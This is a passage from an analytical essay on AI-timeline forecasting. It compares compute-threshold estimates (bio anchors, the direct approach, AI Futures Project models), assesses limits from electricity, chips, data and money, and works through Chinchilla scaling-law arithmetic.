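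Aschenbrenner's count includes no figure for his third ingredient, unhobbling, which he says is hard to measure on the same scale as compute and algorithms. He does cite some partial measurements. Written reasoning was worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics problems, and an Epoch AI survey found gains of 5-fold to 30-fold on many benchmarks from techniques such as giving models tools.

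The omission could change the answer considerably. If unhobbling between GPT-2 and GPT-4 was worth two orders of magnitude, the full step was 6.5 to 8 orders of magnitude, and repeating it would take 1.5 to 3 from new unhobbling on top of the five from compute and algorithms. Aschenbrenner expects gains that large. He cites an experiment with the board game Hex in which 1.2 orders of magnitude more inference compute made up for one order of magnitude less training compute. He estimates that if language models behaved similarly and learned to make good use of 10,000 times as much thinking, the gain would be worth about three orders of magnitude of pretraining. That may well be right, but it is a guess based on a board game, and a gain that large could determine whether the next step matches the last one.

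### Anchoring on the brain

Cotra wrote her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when to expect transformative AI. On the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

Earlier forecasters compared the speed of computers with the speed of the brain. Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Cotra instead asked how much compute it would take to train a model that does about as much computation as a brain. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary of her draft, her key assumption is that such a model would probably be transformative.

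For the versions of the estimate that she trusted most, the calculation has this form:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *D*

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, which Cotra estimated from the brain. *D* is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters. *H* is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience the model needs before it can learn whether it did well. The horizon is very short for predicting the next word and very long for running a research project.

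The compute needed for training depends heavily on the horizon. If *F* is roughly 10¹⁶ and *D* is roughly 10¹⁵, training takes 10³¹ FLOP with a horizon of one second and 10³⁶ FLOP with a horizon of one day (roughly 10⁵ seconds).

Cotra estimated the compute required using short, medium and long horizons and three other anchors: the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood, a model whose size is based on the human genome, and all the computation performed by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. She weighted these estimates to get a probability distribution, then estimated when someone could afford that much compute, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. Her median date was around 2050.

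Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved it about a decade earlier, giving a 15% probability of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, come to think that training with short horizons might be enough, and found recent progress surprisingly fast. The LessWrong page for the update also includes an argument against using the brain's speed as an anchor at all. A brain can get more training data only by living longer or taking in more per second, whereas an AI developer can often add more text. A model much smaller than a brain might therefore reach human level by learning from far more data.

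Scott Alexander revisited the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He drew on John Crox's comparison of later data from Epoch AI with the assumptions made by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023.

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson's assumption | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
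| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the shortfall comes from algorithms. Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, whose result implies algorithmic progress of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered the figure because researchers can tune their methods to a narrow test more easily than to a transformative system. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

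By Alexander's account, the compute required in the model was about twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year from 2020, reaching that level takes nearly 22 years, which gives a date in the early 2040s. At 10.7-fold a year it takes under 12 years, which gives about 2032. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up research, the date moved to 2030.

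The correction changes only the growth rate. The estimate of twelve orders of magnitude remains untested because no transformative system exists to compare it with. Alexander thinks the anchors have held up well because they fit AI's progress so far and his sense of how far it still has to go. But the anchors were supposed to replace that kind of intuition. He also notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so using only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same result. He leaves open whether this was due to good design or luck.

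David Schneider-Joseph raised a more damaging objection in a comment that Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that the AI methods of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons have little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. This is a serious problem because her model then adjusts for algorithmic progress since 2020. If the estimate describes the methods of 2015 or 2025 instead, and algorithms improve threefold a year, the threshold is off by about 2.4 orders of magnitude.

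A model with so many adjustable inputs also invites suspicion about motives. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten wondered whether social pressure had settled the answer in advance, so that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had only one relevant study to use and that nearly everything else in the model was about right. The commenter answered that her 2022 update made about five changes that shortened the timeline, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress, so the model clearly had other inputs she could adjust. Neither can prove the point, but the exchange shows how loosely the comparison with the brain constrains the result. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had earlier criticized the model for using single values instead of ranges for key quantities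 such as algorithmic progress, which he said made it overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median forecast of early 2026.

### How long a model can pass for a human

Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023) presents the case for and against scaling as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic claims that training an AI good enough to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ FLOP. According to a footnote, this is the compute needed to scale up a model of that time until it could write a paper-length text that nobody could distinguish from a human's.

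The reasoning matches a method that Epoch AI published in 2023 as the "direct approach", because it starts from scaling laws and needs no comparison with brains. The gap between a model's loss *L* and *L₀*, the floor in the scaling law, has a useful meaning. It is the average amount of evidence, per token, that an ideal judge reading human text would gain that the model had not written it. The evidence adds up over a long text, so the number of tokens the judge needs is roughly

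*n* = ln(odds) ÷ (*L* − *L₀*)

where "odds" is how sure the judge wants to be and ln is the natural logarithm.

If the gap is 0.01 and the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs about 460 tokens, or roughly a page, because the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6. The gap would have to shrink to 0.00046, about 22 times smaller, for a model to pass for a human over a paper of 10,000 tokens. The scaling law then gives the compute needed to shrink it that far.

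Small changes in the scaling law greatly change how much compute is needed. If the gap falls in proportion to *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵, shrinking it 22-fold takes about nine more orders of magnitude of compute. With the exponent of −0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for modern transformers in small experiments, it takes more than fourteen. The answer also depends on the floor, which researchers can only estimate from models that are still well above it.

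Even if 10³⁵ FLOP is the right figure for this test, it is better read as an upper bound on what human-level AI requires than as an estimate. A model whose papers were indistinguishable from those of good scientists, even to a judge who checked the results, could do much of what scientists do when they write papers. But a model can be useful long before it meets that standard. An ideal judge would identify it by any statistical quirk, such as a fondness for certain words or too few spelling mistakes, and a model that proved theorems better than any person would fail the test for that reason. Real readers are also much worse than an ideal judge at spotting such differences, which lowers the compute requirement further.

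The calculation also covers only text prediction with the methods of the time, leaving out reinforcement learning, extra inference compute and later improvements in algorithms. Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than eight orders of magnitude short of 10³⁵. Yet Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matched expert humans in choosing research directions, at least on tasks with checkable answers. These results suggest that models can acquire skills that matter for research well before they can pass for a human over the length of a paper.

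One weakness of the bound is that it assumes the scaling law holds for many orders of magnitude beyond any experiment. Another is that a paper is only the end of months of work, and a judge who could not check its results might accept a convincing paper with no real research behind it. The bound therefore applies fully only if the judge can tell such a paper from one that reports real research.

The Skeptic uses the figure to argue that data will run out. GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ FLOP, which leaves about ten orders of magnitude to go. Under the Chinchilla rule, half of those should come from extra data, so developers would need about 100,000 times as much text as they seem to have. The Believer replies that the world could afford to scale up GPT-4 another 10,000-fold before spending 1% of its annual output on a model. Better algorithms, training methods and chips could make that equivalent to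 a 100-million-fold increase, and the Believer sees no reason to expect such a model to be only slightly better than GPT-4. The Believer doesn't give a threshold either, but is confident that eight orders of magnitude must be enough. Dwarkesh Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right.

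### Reading the threshold off current trends

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project think today's AI systems are better evidence about the threshold than the brain is. Their model begins with a milestone called the automated coder, currently defined as an AI so useful for coding that the leading developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI assistance. This is much narrower than a human-level system. The later stages, in which AI also learns to choose and interpret experiments, depend on how fast automated research speeds itself up.

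For the automated coder, the calculation runs in a loop:

1. Project the leading developer's compute and research staff.
2. Estimate how much their work improves algorithms, and multiply by training compute to get effective compute.
3. Work out what share of coding tasks AI can do at that level. The share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute rises by successive orders of magnitude.
4. Add the AI's labour to the humans' and return to step 2.

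The milestone arrives when effective compute passes a threshold. Until August 2026, the group set the threshold by fitting a curve to effective compute and time horizons on coding tasks. They guessed how long a horizon an automated coder would need, then extended the curve to find the compute at which it reached that horizon.

The required horizon and the shape of the curve are both uncertain. Kokotajlo asks whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether it would need to be 100 years. An AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the group expects each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last. Others expect doublings to stay equally hard.

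An invented example shows how the two doubts interact. Suppose AI can now do tasks that take a person one working day, and the next doubling of task length requires 0.4 orders of magnitude more effective compute. The table gives the total orders of magnitude needed.

| Horizon required | Each doubling 10% easier than the last | All doublings equally hard | Each doubling 10% harder |
|---|---|---|---|
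| One working year | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 working years | 3.1 | 5.8 | 12.1 |

If each doubling of the time horizon is 10% easier than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after four orders of magnitude more compute, so it hardly matters whether the required horizon is one year or 100. If each doubling is 10% harder than the last, requiring 100 years instead of one adds more than seven orders of magnitude to the compute needed.

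The actual model is just as sensitive. When Kokotajlo replaced his accelerating curve with a plain exponential in December 2025, the predicted arrival of the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034, although using the faster doubling time of recent models brought it forward to 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing the parameter for the difficulty of doublings could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's model uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, partly because it can be hard to see how much a complicated model's results depend on one parameter.

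Kokotajlo has also revised his judgement of the required horizon, cutting it from three years to one in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the same update. With a doubling time of four months, the shorter horizon would by itself account for only about six months of that shift.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other ways to set the threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, who wrote it, prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's programmers. Its simplest form assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a five-month doubling time for uplift minus one, and a threshold of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months,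 so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The full model uses the same evidence differently. The group enters today's uplift and how fast it is growing, and these determine the effective compute at which AI could do all the coding. Nobody has to guess that threshold directly. The weak point is measuring today's uplift. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04-fold to 1.2-fold, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of fourfold in an April 2026 survey, and people may well overestimate how much a tool helps them. Keeping Kokotajlo's other two estimates fixed, the simple version gives these dates:

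| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2× | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4× | 2.7 | September 2027 |

At a growth rate of one order of magnitude a year, the range corresponds to a threshold 1.1 to 2.7 orders of magnitude away. This range is far narrower than the one from time horizons, which helps explain why the group gives uplift the most weight.

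The third way uses the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the model treats each order of magnitude of effective compute as adding a constant number of points. The group extends this relation to the revenue they think the leading company would have when it built an automated coder. If their revenue estimate is ten times too low, the forecast is about a year too early if revenue grows at its historical rate, or 14 to 17 months too early if it grows five- to sevenfold a year, as they expect. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company reserves for customers, and that it may not keep rising exponentially with ability even if those stay the same.

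All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods use the same projections of compute and research, and the same people chose the uncertain inputs for each. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admits that it may have leaned towards its existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift figures.

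The three authors also disagreed widely after adjusting for what the model leaves out. Their median dates for the automated coder, assuming nobody deliberately slows development, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress far more than the model had predicted.

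The AI Futures Project has begun to doubt effective compute as a measure. Measuring it requires a test of whether two models are equally capable, so the measure cannot be more basic than that test. The project now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index by default and says that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability "seems increasingly fraught".

### What three orders of magnitude are worth

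Aschenbrenner's best guess is that expert-level AI needs about five orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4. In Alexander's account of Cotra's model, the requirement is twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3, or near 10³⁵ FLOP, which is about ten above GPT-4. The direct approach also gives a figure near 10³⁵ FLOP, but as an upper bound. These estimates are not strictly comparable, because each is based on the algorithms of a different year and a different definition of success. Even so, a disagreement of three orders of magnitude is well within the normal range for such estimates.

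Its effect on the date depends on how fast effective compute grows. The second column below assumes growth of one order of magnitude a year throughout. The third assumes that rate for four years and a quarter of it afterwards.

| Orders of magnitude still needed | Years at a steady rate | Years if growth slows after year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 20 |

With steady growth, raising the threshold by three orders of magnitude always delays human-level AI by three years. Someone who accepts that growth rate can be very unsure about the threshold and still expect human-level AI within a decade. If growth slows, raising the threshold from two orders of magnitude to five adds six years, and raising it from five to eight adds another twelve.

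Aschenbrenner expects this kind of slowdown in the early 2030s, once spending on AI approaches what the economy can afford and developers have made the easy improvements. He concludes that forecasters should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude of compute instead of years. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that no amount of compute will be enough with present methods and spreads the other 80% evenly over the next ten orders of magnitude. If growth follows the third column, the forecaster should give a 32% chance of human-level AI in the first four years, but only 8% in the next four.

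The even spread and the 20% are both assumptions. Still, the example shows how Aschenbrenner can think that AGI is likely this decade but may be a long way off if it doesn't come by then. It also shows that, if the threshold is very uncertain, the case for short timelines holds only while effective compute keeps growing quickly.

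## Whether the inputs can keep growing

Effective compute can keep growing quickly only if developers find the money, electricity, chips and text for ever larger training runs, or if better algorithms make up for a shortage. The physical compute in a single run is a product of four things:

training FLOP = *H* × *P* × *u* × *T*

*H* is the hardware's value in dollars, *P* is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware can perform, *u* is the share of that top speed the run reaches, and *T* is the run's length in seconds.

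Total training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training runs have become 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the yearly gain in computing power per dollar at about 30%. If *u* has stayed roughly constant, the rest of the growth comes from increased spending on hardware.

| Part of the growth | Factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Ceiling |
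|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware | 2.75× | 0.44 | What companies can earn or borrow |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.3× | 0.11 | No clear date |
| Length of run | 1.4× | 0.15 | About nine months, reached around 2027 |
| Total | 5× | 0.70 | |

Bigger budgets and longer runs therefore supplied about five-sixths of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude, and both have limits. Once runs stop getting longer, compute grows 3.6-fold a year. If hardware spending then rises by only 70% a year, as capital spending at the largest cloud companies has, compute grows 2.2-fold a year. A tenfold increase takes 17 months at today's pace, but it would take almost three years at 2.2-fold annual growth and nearly nine if growth came only from better chips.

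### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each input would allow by then.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity at sites across the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
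| Text and other data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable delays in the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible, and that electricity would run short before other inputs. It mostly didn't address whether anyone would pay for such a run.

The projection started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ in six years, training compute must grow 4.1-fold a year, so the largest run would use about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 and 7 × 10²⁶ in mid-2026. Grok 4 used three times the projected figure for mid-2025. But a year later Epoch AI still knew of no larger run, so the known record had fallen slightly below the projection. Larger runs may exist, since outsiders have had little data on the leading companies' models since early 2025.

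### Electricity

To estimate the power a 2030 training run would need, Epoch AI started with Llama's 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which drew 27 megawatts at 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI expected a run 5,000 times larger to need far less than 5,000 times the power, because chips would become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts (GW), which is still more than any single industrial site was using.

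Construction has gone faster than the 2024 study assumed. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, one of the largest, has about 1.1 GW of capacity and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. An H100's top speed is about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the site could do 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, nearly five times the total used to train Grok 4.

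Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which draws on satellite images and permits, finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the record would grow from 1.1 GW to 5 GW, the top of the range Epoch AI had expected for 2030, in 22 months. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, so computation per watt has grown about 1.4-fold a year.

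The leading companies' total capacity is growing just as fast. OpenAI had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and it forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. In the 2024 study's central estimates, the best-supplied company would have about 10 GW of American capacity in 2030. If OpenAI meets its forecast, it will have that much about three years earlier, though not necessarily all in the United States.

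Disputes over the grid could still slow construction. Epoch AI's 2024 study describes how two utilities tried to limit Amazon to 300 of the 960 megawatts it wanted from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, arguing that the deal avoided shared grid costs. A developer that loses one site can try another, but few sites already have permits and a large power connection. New power stations also take three to five years to arrange, so decisions made by about 2027 will largely determine the supply in 2030. These figures do not indicate a national shortage before 2030.

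### Chips

The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Its *Data Insights* also reports that Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes with Google doubled in one quarter, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's total supply of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

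OpenAI's computing power has grown fourfold a year, faster than the world's, because the company has taken a larger share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their share starts at 20%, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share then reaches 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in about five. On those assumptions, they would have little share left to gain by around 2030, or sooner if Google, Meta and xAI expand as well. After that, the leaders' compute can grow only as fast as chip production.

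AI companies use the same chips to serve customers and to do research. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. The price of an hour of chip time rose about 30% in early 2026. Selling more tokens brings in money to buy chips, but it also uses chips that could have trained the next model.

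More chips alone would not allow training runs of unlimited size. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data within and between chips begins to constrain training runs beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Processing more text in parallel might raise that limit.

### Text

The limit from text depends on how much of it a model needs. The Chinchilla work recommended about 20 tokens for each parameter. A run takes six operations per parameter per token, so a run on *D* tokens uses

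*C* = 6 × (*D*/20) × *D* = 0.3 *D*²

Training with ten times as much compute therefore requires only about 3.2 times as much text. This formula gives about 40 trillion tokens for Grok 4's compute.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by 50% by 2030, and that images, video and sound might triple the total supply of data. After adjusting for quality and for training on the same data several times, it estimated the usable supply in 2030 at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. The lower figure gives 0.3 × (4 × 10¹⁴)², or about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's own lower limit. Because compute rises with the square of the data, the 50-fold range in data becomes a 2,500-fold range in compute.

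If the largest runs had kept growing four- or fivefold a year from Grok 4, they would reach the lower limit in the second half of 2028 and the upper one in the mid-2030s. Some designs would run out of text sooner. A model that works best with 60 tokens per parameter would use up 400 trillion tokens at 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Model-generated text could postpone the limit, but producing it takes compute, so a shortage of text would partly become a greater need for chips.

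### Money

Money looks like the tightest of the four limits after about 2028. Epoch AI counted $156.1 billion of capital spending by the big technology companies in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before. It expected total AI capital spending to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of world output.

Once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, capital spending would have to more than double each year to keep their compute growing fourfold annually, even with better chips. Doubling from $1 trillion in 2027 gives $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks that could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Someone who expects AI to do so by 2029 can accept this reasoning and still expect compute to keep growing, but their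 compute forecast then rests on assuming the economic effects of very capable AI.

People disagree more about the next two years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that lenders will not be the immediate obstacle. It cites the nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Google's chips account for $34.5 billion of the debt. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

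The terms show that lenders have limited trust in Anthropic itself. The largest part of the debt backed by Broadcom pays 5.75% interest, while the part without that backing pays 8.5% and makes up only 13% of the total. Some of the difference compensates the unprotected lenders for being repaid last. Investors did lend against a young company's future revenue, but mostly because Broadcom, an older company, shared the risk. Suppliers like Broadcom can back only so much debt.

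The Information reported the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cited Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that one gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, $1 trillion would buy 20 GW. Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at that rate.

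The AI developers' own budgets are stretched too. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Revenue that quarter was $17 billion, but *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes slower growth and a return to operating losses. Anthropic has also committed to $895.4 billion of future compute spending, about 22 years' worth at the current rate, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It can meet those commitments only if revenue keeps rising steeply. If it doesn't, spending could slow before the leading developers run out of chips to take from others.

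### How much a slowdown would delay human-level AI

Whitfill and colleagues project that a slowdown in compute growth in about 2028 would delay AI's ability to complete one-month tasks by seven years at 80% reliability and by four years at 50%. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the growth needed to reach that level comes after the slowdown.

Their result depends on algorithmic progress slowing along with compute growth. The table below shows how much this assumption matters for a system that needs four more orders of magnitude of effective compute after the end of 2026. Until the end of 2028, physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples each year. The rows give different growth rates for hardware spending from 2029, with chips improving 30% a year throughout.

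| Spending on hardware from 2029 | Algorithms keep improving at the old rate | Algorithms slow in proportion to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.75-fold a year, as before | late 2030 | late 2030 |
| Grows 1.7-fold a year | spring 2031 | early 2032 |
| Stops growing | spring 2032 | early 2038 |

A moderate slowdown in spending delays the date by between six months and a little over a year. The date moves out of the near future only in the bottom right corner, where spending on hardware halts and algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute.

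In the bottom row, the total value of the hardware in a run stays fixed. This is harsher than assuming flat yearly budgets, under which new chips still add to the old ones. If a company's stock of compute has tripled in the past year, two-thirds of it is new. Spending the same amount again on chips that are 30% better would add another 87%. Growth would then slow over several years, which is why Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stop abruptly in 2029.

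### Frontier models from smaller runs

All of this assumes that the largest training run is the quantity that matters. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, co-founder and chief architect of Anthropic, gave a strong reason to doubt that. He wrote that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total, and that many used far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

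Outsiders had guessed much higher. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had put Claude Mythos at around 10²⁷ FLOP, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. McCandlish's statement does not refute that guess, because "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Mythos, the related model Fable, and probably Opus 5.5 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He now assumes about 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. He had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the earlier Opus 4 models, but now thinks they may have used a quarter of that.

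Nesov also suspects that Anthropic trained one of the smaller models, Opus 4.8, partly on the outputs of Mythos. If so, the compute total for Opus 4.8 leaves out the larger run that produced Mythos, and it is weaker evidence of how little compute a developer would need to reach the same level from scratch. The disclosure also supports lowering the threshold in AI laws from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a policy Anthropic has favoured since June 2026.

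Even so, run sizes at Anthropic have grown less than the company once expected. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic told him early that year that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. Most of the far more capable models released in 2026 were still trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

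The case for short timelines is somewhat weaker if a company can reach the frontier with runs a fifth the size of a 2025 record. A chart of rising run sizes would then not explain recent progress, and extrapolating it would be a poor guide to what comes next. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of progress. If that is right, premise 1 depends mostly on algorithmic efficiency, the factor that is hardest to measure.

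The argument that progress will stop when training runs stop growing is weakened at least as much, because ability rose quickly at a company whose runs mostly stayed small. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, says Kaplan thinks a developer might even stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, machine-written training data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it.

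The final training run uses a tiny part of Anthropic's compute. The company probably had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% of top speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days, so one run of that size would take less than 1% of a year's capacity. Anthropic's yearly spending on compute has risen about 90-fold since 2023. That includes compute for serving customers, but even if research's share had fallen to a tenth of its old level, spending on research compute would still have risen ninefold.

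Limits on money, electricity and chips therefore still matter, but mainly because they limit the experiments a company can run. A shortage of text matters less, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 18 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule. Anthropic's next large run may help show how much size still matters. The company has postponed it to January 2027 to work on security and safety research, and Nesov guesses that the run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times his figure for Fable 5.

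## What falling prediction error says about ability

The case for ever larger training runs first rested on prediction error. Premise 2 originally combined two claims: more compute lowers a model's pretraining loss by a predictable amount, and a model with lower loss is more capable. Researchers have measured the first relationship over many orders of magnitude of compute. The second has weaker support, partly because the leading developers have rarely published their models' loss.

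### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

*L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ*

It has the same form as the scaling law that Ho and colleagues started from. *L*, *N* and *D* are the loss, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, *E* is the irreducible loss (*L₀* in the earlier version), and *A*, *B*, α and β are fitted constants. (Here *E* is not effective compute and *A* is not algorithmic efficiency.) The first fraction is the error due to the model's limited size, and the second is the error due to its limited training text. Their sum is the reducible loss.

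The published values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla itself, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

*L* = 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937

Under these constants, a developer with ten times as much compute should use about 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much text, which is close to the equal split that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Since 2.8⁰·³⁴ and 3.5⁰·²⁸ are both about 1.42, each fraction falls to 1/1.42, or about 0.70, of its former value.

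| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 10× | 0.173 | 1.863 |
| 100× | 0.122 | 1.812 |
| 1,000× | 0.085 | 1.775 |

Increasing compute a thousandfold removes about two-thirds of the reducible loss but lowers the total loss by only 8%. The third tenfold increase lowers the loss half as much as the first.

In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula to data read off one of the paper's charts, because the published constants fit those data poorly. They got *E* = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With these exponents, 1,000 times as much compute leaves 29% of the reducible loss instead of 35%. The change in *E* matters more. Both versions give Chinchilla nearly the same total loss, but the refit puts the reducible part at 0.157 instead of 0.247. The estimated room for improvement shrank by more than a third without any new training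 runs, because the floor *E* can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from the fit.

### From average error to particular abilities

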